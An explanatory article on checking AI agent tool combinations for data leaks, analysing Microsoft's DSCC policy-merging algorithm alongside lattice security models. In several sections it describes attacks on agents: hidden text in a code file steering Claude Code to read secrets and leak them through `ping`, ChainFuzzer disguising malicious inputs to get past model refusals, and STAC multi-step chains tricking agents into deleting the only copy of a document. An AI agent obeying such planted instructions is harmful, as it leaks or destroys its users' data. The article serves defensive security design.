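# Permission systems for AI agent tool chains: checking tool combinations in advance and tracking data at run time

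## Why permitted tools can be unsafe together

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model works towards a user's goal by operating other software. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a planner, which breaks the task into steps, from an actor, which carries them out; in simple agents one model does both. The agent reaches the outside world through tools, which are functions that fetch information (search the web, read a file) or change something (send an email, run a command). In a tool call, the model writes a tool's name and arguments. The surrounding software then runs the function and adds the result to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next step. A session is one run of an agent under one set of permissions, and a tool chain is the set or sequence of tools the agent uses in that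 session.

Agents get many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which a separate program, the MCP server, describes its tools to an agent and runs them on request. A company might connect one server for its file store and another for a web browser. Different people may have written the two servers, and quite possibly nobody has reviewed them together.

The simplest permission systems judge each tool, or each call, separately. But data moves between calls, and *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. In a direct dependency, part of one tool's output becomes an argument to the next, as when a search returns an address and a download tool fetches it. In an indirect dependency, one tool stores something in a file, database record, index or cache, and another tool reads it later. The model chooses tools and arguments as it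 goes, so the same request can produce different sequences of calls on different runs.

### Two breaches made of permitted steps

The file-reader example comes from Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*. An agent has a file-reading tool and an HTTP client, which sends requests to web servers. The security team has approved the file reader for internal documents, because it moves nothing out of the organisation. It has approved the HTTP client for outside servers, on the understanding that the client handles public data. The agent then makes two calls:

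1. It uses the file reader to open an internal document. The check passes, and the text enters the model's context.
2. It uses the HTTP client to contact an outside server, with text from the document in the body of the request. The check passes again, since the client may contact outside servers.

The document has now leaked because neither check covers the path from the first call's output to the second call's input. Scanning outgoing requests for the document's wording would catch an exact copy but could easily miss a paraphrase, and language models often paraphrase.

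This can happen by accident or through prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes such an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Hidden text in a code file instructed the agent to read secrets, such as access keys, from a settings file and then run `ping`, an ordinary network command. `ping` looks up a machine's name before contacting it, and that lookup carried the secrets to the attacker's server. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that can send data to unknown places, but it had mistakenly exempted `ping`.

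A second kind of breach happens when data stays inside the system but reaches a tool that isn't approved to handle it. Schneider and colleagues sort data into four classes of rising sensitivity: Public, Internal, Confidential and Restricted. Their example pairs a database query tool that handles Confidential data with a planning tool approved only for Internal data. The database tool operates under "least privilege" (AC-6 in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls), which limits each program to the access it needs. The planning tool has only the more basic "access enforcement" (AC-3). If the agent passes query results to the planning tool, that tool processes Confidential data without the protection that Schneider and colleagues say the class requires.

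Only three of the six Confidential policies in the paper's own tool catalogue list AC-6, so the catalogue is less consistent than the example suggests. The general point still holds, because organisations attach handling rules to a data class and nobody has checked that a tool reviewed for a lower class follows them. The harm depends on the tool. A planner exposes the data if it saves its task list where a whole department can read it, but probably does very little harm if it only reorders a few lines and keeps nothing. The two examples also need different defences, because a rule that checks data only where it leaves the system will stop the file-reader breach but miss the planning-tool breach.

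### How common such faults are

Wu and colleagues searched for multi-tool faults in 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools in total. Their program, ChainFuzzer, first read the tools' source code to find sinks, here meaning tools in which an input can reach a risky operation such as running a command or querying a database. It found 199 sinks and traced which other tools could feed each one, which gave 2,388 candidate chains. For each chain, it wrote a request and revised it until the agent, running GPT-5.1, followed the chain five times in a row. This worked for 2,213 chains. Finally, it planted a malicious input, either in the user's request or in content that a tool fetched, and looked for the harmful effect at the sink.

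The search confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of them (82.7%) needed more than one tool. In the motivating example, a user asks for a patch to fix a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it to a file and runs the file. Each of these steps is reasonable for the task, but together the steps let a stranger's code run on the user's machine.

Schneider and colleagues cite these numbers in support of a system for protecting data classes, but all five types of fault in the study are injection faults, in which untrusted input reaches a powerful operation. None is a leak of Confidential data into the wrong tool. The 82.7% also depends on how one counts, because there are more vulnerabilities than sink tools. Some sinks must therefore account for several vulnerabilities, and one repair might close more than one. The figures also describe what a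 determined tester can trigger. In a sample of confirmed faults, the original malicious input worked in 18.2% of trials, against 88.6% once ChainFuzzer had disguised it to get past the model's refusals. The study is good evidence that testing tools singly misses most of the reachable faults, but it doesn't measure how often agents leak documents in daily use.

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), an attack study, tested the models' own behaviour with chains of two to six tool calls in which every call but the last looks harmless. In one chain, the attacker asks the agent to compress an important document, then to delete the original as a duplicate, then to clear out old ZIP files. Carrying out the last request destroys the only remaining copy.

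One model plans each chain, and another copy of it tests the calls in a simulated environment. A further model writes innocent-sounding requests that would lead to the early steps. The target agent receives those steps as a ready-made conversation history, and the attacker then has up to three turns to get it to make the final call. Li and colleagues ran 483 cases against eight models from 2024 or 2025: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-405B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large, Mistral-Small and Magistral-Small. The attack succeeded in 91.2% of cases on average. Schneider and colleagues report this as a success rate above 90% across eight models, but only the average and seven of the eight models exceeded 90%. The rate for Magistral-Small was 77.8%, partly because it sometimes wasn't capable enough to complete the task.

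On a subset of 390 cases, the full attack succeeded 95.1% of the time, while a single request for the same harmful goal, with no history before it, succeeded 72.8% of the time. The chain therefore added about 22 percentage points. The main experiment also gave the attacker full knowledge of the tools and data. When Li and colleagues moved to 32 tasks on real MCP servers, with an attacker who saw only the tools' descriptions, the success rate fell to 35.5%.

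As a defence, Li and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to weigh harms and benefits over the whole conversation before every tool call. Attack success on the first turn dropped from 87.4% to 58.6%, but by the third turn it was back up to 86.7%. Asking the model to watch for bad combinations is evidently not enough, at least for models of that generation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes more generally that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce the rules in the software around it.

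### Labels, and how to combine them

The theory for such rules is about fifty years old. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, observed that most access controls govern immediate access to an object and ignore the paths that information can take afterwards. Denning's remedy was to put the rule on the flow itself. Each piece of data carries a label, in the simplest case its data class. Data may flow from class A to class B only if B is at least as sensitive as A. An operator, written ⊕, gives the class of anything derived from several inputs. Where the classes form a single ladder, the operator picks the stricter one:

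A ⊕ B = max(A, B)

A memo that draws on a Public price list and a Confidential salary table is therefore Confidential.

Denning also considers labels with no ranking among them, such as the marks "medical", "financial" and "criminal" on records. Data that combines medical and financial records carries both marks and may go only where both are acceptable. In every case, the result takes the lowest class that is at least as strict as each input. A set of classes is a lattice if any two classes have such a class, and also a highest class that is no stricter than either.

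Under these rules, if A may flow to B, and B to C, then A may flow to C. Denning shows that, as a consequence, a sequence of operations is secure whenever each operation in it is secure. Permitted flows therefore cannot combine into a breach, provided that the labels are right and the system tracks every flow. Approving tools individually gives no such guarantee, because those checks concern access.

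Applying the stricter-label rule to a whole session produces a high-water mark, which is the most sensitive class reached so far and never falls. The idea goes back to ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that ran in the Pentagon in the late 1960s. Landwehr explains in a survey for the US Naval Research Laboratory that ADEPT-50 gave each new file the level of the most sensitive file the job had opened since log-in. He also noted that because the mark never drops, harmless files end up with high classifications, people get used to lowering them, and a wrongful lowering becomes harder to spot. One more precise approach is to label individual values, as a system named ChainCaps does.

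### Who may read, and where data may go

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began the best-known model of confidentiality, though the rule on writing came in their later work. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, states the two rules for subjects, meaning running programs, and objects, meaning containers of information such as files:

- A subject may read an object only if the subject's label is at least as high as the object's ("no read up").
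- A subject may write to an object only if the object's label is at least as high as the subject's ("no write down").

Each of the two example breaches violates one of these rules. An agent that has read an Internal document is a subject at Internal level, so it writes down when it posts to an outside server, which is Public. The planning tool is also a subject at Internal level, so it reads up when it receives Confidential query results.

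The rule against writing to a lower classification level applies to programs, not people. Sandhu explains that organisations trust a cleared person to keep secrets out of an unclassified memo, but a program may contain hidden code that copies them in. Unless we know what a program does internally, we have to assume that anything it has read may appear in anything it writes. The same assumption fits language models, because a model mixes everything in its context and separating one document's influence from another's remains a research problem.

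Both rules compare two kinds of label, a classification and a clearance. A classification belongs to data and records how sensitive the data is. A clearance belongs to a person, program or tool and records the most sensitive data the holder may receive. Copies and summaries keep the classification of the original data, but a clearance changes only when somebody with authority changes it. Denning explains that if clearances rose with whatever a user had read, an unclassified user could obtain a top-secret clearance by opening top-secret files. Likewise, when the planning tool receives Confidential text, the text remains Confidential and the session's high-water mark rises, but the tool's clearance is still Internal.

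Agent systems do not always distinguish a tool's clearance from the classification of the data it has actually handled. In the Dynamic Security Control Compositor, which Schneider and colleagues propose, each tool has a policy, a machine-readable statement of what data the tool may handle and where it may send it. One field in the policy gives the highest class of data that the tool handles. The system uses this field as the tool's clearance and also to update the high-water mark, as though it were the classification of actual data. A file reader approved for Confidential documents therefore raises the mark to Confidential before it has opened any of them.

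The ChainFuzzer faults show that protecting confidentiality is not enough. Running a downloaded script discloses nothing by itself, but it gives untrustworthy content control of a powerful tool. Biba's model addresses this by reversing the two rules and using labels to record integrity, or trustworthiness. In the strict version, a subject may read only objects at least as trustworthy as itself and write only to objects no more trustworthy than itself. A code-execution tool with a high integrity label could not read a file from the open web.

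Sandhu shows that the two models are mathematically the same, except that the direction of permitted flow is reversed, and that a system can enforce both if it keeps two separate labels. With a single shared label, the opposing rules would let each subject access only objects at its own level. With two labels, a summary of a Confidential report and an anonymous web page is Confidential and untrusted, because it takes the stricter value for each label, which is the higher sensitivity and the lower integrity.

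### Checks before the session and checks during it

A system can apply these rules in a static check before the agent starts or in a runtime check while it works. The static check uses the list of requested tools and their declared policies to compare what each tool may handle with where each may send data. It cannot use the files the agent will open, the order of its calls or the contents of its messages, because these are not yet known. The runtime check can use the actual document, its label and the call the agent is about to make, but not the calls that will follow.

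A static check rejects the combination of the file reader and the HTTP client because one may read Confidential files and the other can reach the internet. That rejection is needless if the agent was only going to open press releases. A runtime check would admit both tools, let the agent read and post press releases, and block the HTTP client once the agent had opened a Confidential memo. By then the agent may be halfway through its task, with no permitted way to finish. Static checks can also be too permissive. Schneider and colleagues point out that a file reader approved for files up to Confidential might, in practice, open a Restricted document, which comparing declared policies would not reveal.

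Denning weighed the same choice for ordinary programs and listed three advantages of checking in advance. The program is known to be secure before it runs, the checks do not slow it down, and they are easier to understand because they apply to the program's text rather than to machine instructions. Knowing that the program is secure before it runs also prevents a leak that runtime checks can create. If a runtime check blocks forbidden operations and logs them, a malicious program could attempt them on purpose to encode a secret in the log.

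Denning's advance check, however, examined a finished program, with every possible flow written down in it. An agent has no such text, because the model makes up the sequence as it goes. A static check on an agent usually has only the set of tools to work with, so it must allow for any order and any data that their policies permit. It is therefore much coarser than Denning's check and more likely to block harmless work. The runtime check avoids this problem but depends on correct data labels, so it will let through a Confidential memo that somebody filed as Public.

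## Combining tool policies before a session starts

Schneider and colleagues at Microsoft designed the Dynamic Security Control Compositor (DSCC) in two parts, one static and one for runtime. The static part runs at "session checkout", when the agent's software requests a set of tools. DSCC merges the tools' policies into one policy for the whole session. It then either issues a time-limited token or refuses the request and names the conflicting tools and the security control at issue. The runtime part takes over once the agent starts opening files.

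### What a tool policy contains

A policy has six parts. For tool number i, Schneider and colleagues write it as Pᵢ = (Bᵢ, Cᵢ, φᵢ, dᵢ, Zᵢ, τᵢ).

| Part | Symbol | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Control bindings | Bᵢ | Controls from NIST SP 800-53, each set to ALLOW, RESTRICT or DENY |
| Data class | Cᵢ | The most sensitive class the tool handles, from Public up to Restricted |
| Transmission prohibition | φᵢ | 1 if the tool's data must stay inside the organisation, otherwise 0 |
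| Flow direction | dᵢ | Whether the tool sends data out, receives it, does both or works only internally |
| Network zones | Zᵢ | The parts of the network where the tool may run (any, if the policy lists none) |
| Session lifetime | τᵢ | The longest session the tool may join, in hours (48 by default) |

The control bindings refer to NIST controls, which are requirements on an organisation and have no built-in settings. In NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, AC-4 ("information flow enforcement") requires an organisation to enforce its approved rules on where information may travel. SC-7 ("boundary protection") requires it to monitor and control communications at the system's outer edge. DSCC adds a level to each control: ALLOW permits an operation, RESTRICT audits it and DENY blocks it. In the paper's example catalogue of 11 controls, AC-4 and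 SC-7 default to DENY and the other nine to RESTRICT.

A tool still works when its policy contains a DENY. The File Reader policy, for example, sets AC-4 to DENY, which forbids certain flows of data in any session that includes the tool, but the tool can still read files. DSCC checks for those flows in the last step of its algorithm.

The flow direction matters because three of the algorithm's rejection rules apply only when the chain contains an outbound tool. DSCC counts a tool as outbound if its flags include "outbound" but not "internal-only". If an author sets both flags by mistake, DSCC treats the tool as internal.

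Someone has to write these policies, because tools rarely come with one. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, an MCP tool can declare four yes-or-no hints: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside parties. None of these hints specifies a data class, and clients must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In March 2026, a proposal for sensitivity annotations was still a draft.

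The two systems also handle missing information differently. MCP applies worst-case defaults to a tool without hints, including that it may destroy things and contact outsiders. In DSCC, a policy without zones permits every zone, and a control missing from the policy is not used in the calculation for that tool. Forgetting an entry in a DSCC policy can therefore make the check less strict.

### The Most Restrictive Set algorithm

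Schneider and colleagues call the merging procedure the Most Restrictive Set algorithm. It takes the policies of the n requested tools, a mode (clearance or taint) and, optionally, C₀, the class of the data the session starts with. C₀ is Public unless the request gives a higher class. The algorithm returns either a rejection or an effective control set, E, which governs the whole session.

Step 1 checks whether any policies directly contradict each other. A chain fails if one policy prohibits external transmission while another explicitly permits operation on the public internet. DSCC also does a preliminary check of the data-flow rules in this step, so a request that cannot succeed fails before merging starts.

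Step 2 resolves the controls. If lᵢ(c) is the level that tool i's policy gives to control c, the level for the session is

L_eff(c) = max lᵢ(c), taken over the tools that declare c

The levels rise from ALLOW through RESTRICT to DENY, so a single DENY overrides any number of ALLOWs. Schneider and colleagues contrast this with a majority vote, in which several permissive tools could override a strict one. DSCC also records which policy supplied the winning level, so an administrator can trace a later rejection to its cause.

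AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, follows a similar principle in Cedar, its language for access rules. Cedar allows a request only if some "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. A matching "forbid" rejects the request immediately, whereas a DENY in DSCC can reject a chain only in Step 4, which compares it with the chain's data flow. Schneider and colleagues write that each of the four steps can reject a chain, but Step 2 in their pseudocode only computes the maximum levels.

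Step 3 combines the data-flow fields:

C_eff = max(C₀, C₁, …, Cₙ)

φ_eff = max(φ₁, …, φₙ)

Z_eff = Z₁ ∩ Z₂ ∩ … ∩ Zₙ

C_eff is the high-water mark, φ_eff is 1 if any tool prohibits transmission, and Z_eff contains the zones that every tool permits. DSCC then applies four rules:

- Clearance check: reject the chain if any tool has Cᵢ < C_eff.
- Prohibition rule: reject it if φ_eff = 1 and the chain contains an outbound tool.
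- Boundary rule: reject it if C_eff is Confidential or higher and the chain contains an outbound tool.
- Zone rule: reject it if Z_eff is empty.

Taint mode switches off only the clearance check. The other three rules and Steps 1, 2 and 4 stay on in both modes.

The clearance check passes only if all the tools have exactly the same class, because C_eff is at least as high as every Cᵢ. This is stricter than an ordinary clearance, which also lets its holder work on less sensitive material. A tool approved for Restricted data cannot share a session with a tool approved for Confidential data, even if the task needs only Public files, because the Restricted tool raises the high-water mark by being on the list.

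Schneider and colleagues illustrate taint mode with a Public HTTP client that may process Confidential data as long as the output stays Confidential. The boundary rule forbids this if the client is outbound, as it is in their catalogue, so the example works only for a client that the policy confines to internal servers. The File Reader (Confidential) and the Planning tool (Internal) make a better example. Neither is outbound, so taint mode accepts the pair, while clearance mode rejects it.

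An explicit prohibition adds protection only in chains whose data is Public or Internal, because the boundary rule already keeps outbound tools away from more sensitive data. In the paper's catalogue, only the VPN Gateway, Bash Executor and Air-gapped Lab policies set the prohibition, and all three are Confidential or Restricted, so the prohibition never changes a static verdict there.

Step 4 brings the controls and the data flow together. NIST leaves the flow rules under AC-4 for each organisation to define, and DSCC supplies one fixed rule. It rejects the chain if all three of these conditions hold:

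- The chain contains an outbound tool.
- C_eff is above Public.
- A control on boundaries or information flow, such as AC-4 or SC-7, stands at DENY.

This step protects Internal data, because the boundary rule applies only to data classed as Confidential or higher. The protection depends on configuration. If an organisation lowered AC-4 and SC-7 to RESTRICT everywhere, the algorithm would let an outbound tool share a session with Internal data. This would be true even in clearance mode if the outbound tool were itself classed as Internal.

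If the chain passes all four steps, DSCC sets the session's lifetime to the shortest that any tool allows, τ_eff = min(τ₁, …, τₙ), and returns E.

### One chain through the four steps

Suppose an agent has to read a file of sales figures, analyse it with a short program and save the result. It requests tools under three policies from the paper's appendix: File Reader, Code Interpreter and File Writer. The appendix lists no zones, so every zone is open. A dash means the policy does not declare the control.

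| | File Reader | Code Interpreter | File Writer | Whole session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data class | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential |
| Flow direction | Internal-only | Internal-only | Internal-only | No outbound tool |
| Prohibition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lifetime (hours) | 48 | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| AC-3, access enforcement | RESTRICT | RESTRICT | RESTRICT | RESTRICT |
| AC-4, information flow | DENY | – | – | DENY |
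| AC-6, least privilege | – | RESTRICT | RESTRICT | RESTRICT |
| SI-4, system monitoring | – | RESTRICT | – | RESTRICT |
| AU-2, event logging | – | – | RESTRICT | RESTRICT |

Step 1 finds no contradiction because none of the policies prohibits transmission. Step 2 produces the control levels in the last column, including the DENY on AC-4, which comes from the File Reader alone. In Step 3, the high-water mark is Confidential and all three tools have that class, so the clearance check passes. The prohibition and boundary rules don't apply because the chain has no outbound tool, and the zone rule passes because every zone is open. Step 4 finds AC-4 at DENY but no outbound tool. DSCC accepts the chain in both modes and issues a token valid for at most 12 hours.

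If the agent also asks for the Planning tool, clearance mode rejects the chain because the tool's level, Internal, is below Confidential. Taint mode accepts the chain with the same effective control set as before, since Planning declares only AC-3 and a lifetime of 48 hours. The least-privilege control, AC-6, now formally covers the Planning tool, but the algorithm never tests whether the tool can operate under least privilege. Doubt about that was the original objection to giving it Confidential data.

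The Bash Executor, which runs shell commands, causes the opposite problem. It is a Restricted tool, so adding it to the original three raises the high-water mark to Restricted, above the level of the other tools. Clearance mode therefore rejects the chain. Taint mode accepts it, but with a ban on transmission and a four-hour lifetime.

Clearance mode rejects the HTTP Client because it is a Public tool in a Confidential session, and taint mode rejects it under the boundary rule.

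None of these chains fails at Step 4, but the pair of the Wiki Reader and the Email Sender does. Both tools are Internal, so they pass the clearance check, and Internal data does not trigger the boundary rule. However, the Email Sender is outbound, and the two policies bring AC-4 and SC-7 into the session at DENY, so Step 4 rejects the pair.

The email policy fails even on its own. The Email Sender is an outbound Internal tool with SC-7 at DENY, so it meets all three conditions of Step 4 without a second tool. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the policy is incompatible with every other policy in the catalogue, but their tests start at two tools and so do not show that it fails alone. To use the tool, an organisation could lower its SC-7 binding to RESTRICT, but it still could not combine the tool with the Wiki Reader, which has AC-4 at DENY.

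All these verdicts assume that the policies describe the tools correctly. The catalogue lists the Bash Executor as internal-only, but a shell can usually reach the network, as the `ping` attack on Claude Code showed. If the real shell has network access, DSCC will still approve it in either mode, and the shell could read a Restricted file and send it out without any other tool. The Model Context Protocol blog advises anyone who needs a guarantee against leaks to use network controls or a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) rather than a declaration. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which presents another rule-based checker for agent tools, cautions that executable rules do not prove that a policy is complete. Its recommendations include test scenarios written by independent authors and mutation tests, which introduce deliberate errors to see whether the test suite catches them.

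### Why adding a tool never loosens the restrictions

Schneider and colleagues state a monotonicity invariant: if an agent adds a tool to a chain, the new effective control set is at least as restrictive as the old one in every respect. To see why, take the set for n tools and merge in one more policy:

- Controls: max(L_eff(c), lₙ₊₁(c)) ≥ L_eff(c)
- Data class: max(C_eff, Cₙ₊₁) ≥ C_eff
- Prohibition: max(φ_eff, φₙ₊₁) ≥ φ_eff
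- Zones: Z_eff ∩ Zₙ₊₁ ⊆ Z_eff
- Lifetime: min(τ_eff, τₙ₊₁) ≤ τ_eff

Each line holds whatever the new policy contains, because it depends only on the operator. A maximum is never smaller than any of its inputs, a minimum is never larger, and an intersection contains only what is in every set. Other operators would break the guarantee. With a majority vote on controls, two new tools with ALLOW could override an existing DENY. With a union of zones, a new tool could open a part of the network that the other tools' policies excluded.

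The rejection rules behave the same way, because a larger chain still contains every outbound tool and every strict setting of the smaller one. Once DSCC rejects a set of tools, it will therefore reject every larger set that contains them. Even if a chain included a tool that reliably redacted a Confidential report before the HTTP Client posted it, DSCC would still reject the chain, because no policy can lower the high-water mark. Schneider and colleagues took their ordered labels from Bell and LaPadula's model but deliberately left out its exemption for trusted subjects, which are programs permitted to write to a lower level.

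They also argue that monotonicity makes review modular, so when someone adds a tool to an approved chain, a reviewer only has to assess what the new tool contributes. This is true of restrictions, but a new tool also brings new abilities. For example, adding an HTTP client to a set of internal file tools gives the data a way out. The software therefore still has to run every rejection rule on the enlarged chain, even if the human reviewer looks only at the new policy.

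DSCC cannot apply the boundary rule to a newly requested tool using only the old effective control set, E. As the paper defines it, E holds the control levels, data class, prohibition, zones and lifetime, but does not record whether the chain already contains an outbound tool. DSCC needs that information if, for example, a taint-mode session has only the HTTP Client and the agent then requests the File Reader. An implementation must either store it or go back to the original policies.

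### Why checking pairs is not enough

An organisation might hope to check every pair of tools once, keep a table of the permitted pairs and assemble sessions from it. Schneider and colleagues show with an example about zones why this fails. Three tools may run in the following zones:

- Z₁ = {A, B}
- Z₂ = {B, C}
- Z₃ = {A, C}

The first two tools can work together in zone B, the first and third in zone A, and the second and third in zone C, so every pair passes. But no zone is on all three lists (Z₁ ∩ Z₂ ∩ Z₃ is empty), so DSCC rejects the triple. Zone A might be the office network, B a laboratory network and C a "demilitarised zone", NIST's term for a subnetwork that keeps publicly accessible systems separate from internal ones.

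Schneider and colleagues describe zone intersection as the only one of their operators that can cause a failure invisible in pairs. That holds for the operators taken singly, but Step 4 combines three conditions, and in taint mode each condition can come from a different tool. Consider these three hypothetical tools:

- A publishing tool is Public and outbound, with SC-7 at RESTRICT.
- A planning tool is Internal and internal-only, with no control on information flow.
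- An archive reader is Public and internal-only, with AC-4 at DENY.

Any two of the publishing tool, the planning tool and the archive reader pass together, but Step 4 rejects a session that contains all three, even with no zones involved. The publishing and planning tools pass because neither has a DENY. The publishing tool and the archive reader pass because all their data is Public, and the planning tool and the archive reader pass because neither is outbound. Clearance mode would have caught the problem earlier because the publishing and planning tools have different classes. The problem cannot arise in the paper's own catalogue, where every outbound policy has SC-7 at DENY, but it could in an organisation that sets its levels differently.

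DSCC avoids both problems by merging the policies of the full set. The algorithm needs only one or two passes over the requested policies. A table for the catalogue's 32 tools would have 496 pairs and still be wrong for some larger sets.

### Why the order of the tools makes no difference

Maximum, minimum and intersection give the same result however their inputs are ordered, grouped or repeated; for example, max(A, A) = A. DSCC therefore returns the same verdict for "File Reader, then HTTP Client" as for "HTTP Client, then File Reader", and listing a tool twice does not change the verdict. Denning also required the result of the ⊕ operator not to depend on order, because a product of three values should have the same class whichever two the program multiplies first.

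However, whether tool calls leak data can depend on their order. The file-reader breach happens only if the agent reads the document before it posts, but DSCC rejects the two tools even if the agent would post first.

The request fixes which tools the agent may use, but the static half does not limit the agent to one call per tool or to the order in which it listed them. With a token for both tools, an agent could post a harmless query, read the file and then post again. DSCC must therefore judge the set by its worst possible sequence, even when the agent intended a safe one.

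## What clearance mode and taint mode each allow

Schneider and colleagues measured how often their algorithm rejects tools by running it on every pair and triple in the example catalogue. The catalogue has 32 tools under 16 policies. Tools with the same security needs share a policy, so there are results for both tools and policies. Ten of the tools model common office systems, such as a database, a wiki and a Slack messenger. The other 22 imitate a coding agent's tools, and some of their names, such as TodoWrite, EnterWorktree and CronCreate, also appear in Anthropic's *Tools reference*, the list of tools built into Claude Code.

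| Combinations | Total | Clearance: allowed | Clearance: blocked | Taint: allowed | Taint: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy pairs | 120 | 25 | 79.2% | 69 | 42.5% |
| Policy triples | 560 | 25 | 95.5% | 221 | 60.5% |
| Tool pairs | 496 | 144 | 71.0% | 335 | 32.5% |
| Tool triples | 4,960 | 461 | 90.7% | 2,610 | 47.4% |

A system's compositional reach is the share of combinations it allows. For policy pairs, it is 20.8% in clearance mode and 57.5% in taint mode. The paper counts each tool pair once in each order, which makes 992 pairs, but this doesn't affect the percentages because order never changes a verdict.

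### How the counts arise

All of these numbers follow from the sizes of a few groups. A group of n policies contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. Clearance mode rejects anything that spans two data classes, so its allowed combinations are the ones inside each class:

| Group | Policies | Tools | Policy pairs | Policy triples | Tool pairs | Tool triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
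| Restricted | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Confidential | 6 | 13 | 15 | 20 | 78 | 286 |
| Internal, except email | 4 | 11 | 6 | 4 | 55 | 165 |
| Public | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Email (Internal, outbound) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Allowed in clearance mode | 16 | 32 | 25 | 25 | 144 | 461 |

It is a coincidence that the policy pairs and the policy triples both come to 25.

Taint mode drops the clearance check, so the Restricted, Confidential and Internal groups merge into one. Leaving out email, the merged group has 12 policies, none of them outbound, which form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. The three Public policies are all outbound and can still combine only with each other, which adds 3 pairs for a total of 69. The two groups form 220 + 1 = 221 triples. The 12 policies cover 26 tools, which form 325 pairs and 2,600 triples. The Public tools add 10 of each, for totals of 335 tool pairs and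 2,610 tool triples.

Schneider and colleagues attribute 91 of clearance mode's 95 rejected pairs to the clearance check. The check was the first rule to reject those pairs, but the count overstates its contribution. Taint mode also rejects 47 of the 91, because they pair an outbound tool with more sensitive data and a later rule catches them. The clearance check alone blocks the other 44.

The paper attributes the lower block rates for tools to shared policies, since many tools share a policy and two tools under the same policy always pass. This accounts for only part of the difference. Without these 29 pairs, clearance mode would still block 75.4% of tool pairs and taint mode 34.5%. In taint mode, the larger reason is that outbound policies make up a quarter of the policies but cover only 6 of the 32 tools.

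### Longer chains

Block rates rise with the length of the chain because one rejected pair is enough to block a triple. In this catalogue, every rejected triple also contains a rejected pair, because the failures that pair checks miss can't arise here. The same reasoning therefore applies to longer chains. With four policies, clearance mode blocks 99.1% of combinations and taint mode blocks 72.8%. With five, the figures are 99.9% and 81.9%.

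For an agent that loads many tools at once, the size of the largest permitted session is probably more informative than the percentages. That session has 13 tools in clearance mode and 26 in taint mode. Of the 22 coding tools, nine are Confidential (reading and editing files, managing sub-agents), ten are Internal (planning, scheduling, managing working copies of the code), two are Public (fetching and searching web pages) and one, the shell, is Restricted. In clearance mode, an agent that can edit code has no shell for running tests and can't keep a to-do list. In taint mode, it can use 20 of the 22 tools, all but the two for the web.

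Chains within one class almost always pass, and Schneider and colleagues conclude from this that running DSCC on every session has little downside. That doesn't follow for clearance mode, because ordinary coding work in their own catalogue crosses three or four classes.

### Why email combines with nothing

The Email Sender is the only policy in the catalogue that is both Internal and outbound. In clearance mode, 11 of the other 15 policies fail the clearance check against it because their class is different. The remaining four are Internal and pass that check, but the algorithm's last step rejects these pairs because the email policy alone meets all the conditions for rejection.

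Taint mode gives the same result through different rules. The eight Confidential and Restricted policies fail the boundary rule, and the four Internal and three Public policies fail in the last step. The Public policies fail there because the email policy itself raises the session to Internal.

No agent under this catalogue can therefore send an email in either mode, even one that announces a public event. This looks like an accident of configuration. An organisation has two simple ways to repair it:

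- It could keep email at Internal and lower its setting for SC-7, the boundary control, to RESTRICT. Email could then join the Planning, Worktree and Scheduler policies.
- It could reclassify email as Public. Email could then join the HTTP Client, Slack Notifier and Cloud Upload policies.

Either repair allows three more pairs in each mode, which lowers the block rates to 76.7% and 40.0%. But the resulting configurations protect different things, because the first repair lets an agent email out text from Internal tools and the second does not.

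### What the 44 extra pairs expose

Of the 44 pairs that only taint mode allows, 24 join a Confidential policy to an Internal one, 12 join Restricted to Confidential, and 8 join Restricted to Internal. None includes an outbound tool, so both modes stop the file-reader breach, in which an agent posts an internal document to an outside server.

Clearance mode blocks the planning-tool breach, in which Confidential query results reach a tool approved only for Internal data. Taint mode allows it, because Database Query with Planning is one of the 24 pairs. DSCC's runtime half doesn't catch the breach either, because all three of its checks cover only data leaving the organisation. Schneider and colleagues describe the choice of mode as a balance between compositional reach and the work of approving tools, and they deny that it sacrifices security. This is fair for data that leaves the organisation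 but not for exposure between internal tools, because taint mode switches off the only rule that would have stopped a breach their own introduction uses as a warning.

For Internal data, the two modes' agreement on what may leave also depends on SC-7 staying at DENY. Taint mode rejects 51 pairs, all of which include an outbound tool. The boundary rule, which no setting can switch off, covers 32 of them. The other 19 involve nothing more sensitive than Internal data and fail only because some control is set to DENY. If the organisation lowered SC-7 to RESTRICT in all four outbound policies, taint mode would accept 15 of the 19. The Wiki Reader's own DENY on information flow would still block the other four. Clearance mode would accept only three: email with Planning, Worktree or Scheduler.

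The modes also differ in how much data a wrong policy entry could expose. Suppose an organisation marks a planning tool as internal-only, but the tool's supplier stores every task list on its own servers. Clearance mode confines the tool to sessions with other Internal tools, so the supplier should receive Internal data at worst. Taint mode allows the tool in the same session as a legal archive or a salary database, so Restricted text could reach the supplier. Clearance mode limits the damage in this case, although it was not designed to defend against false declarations.

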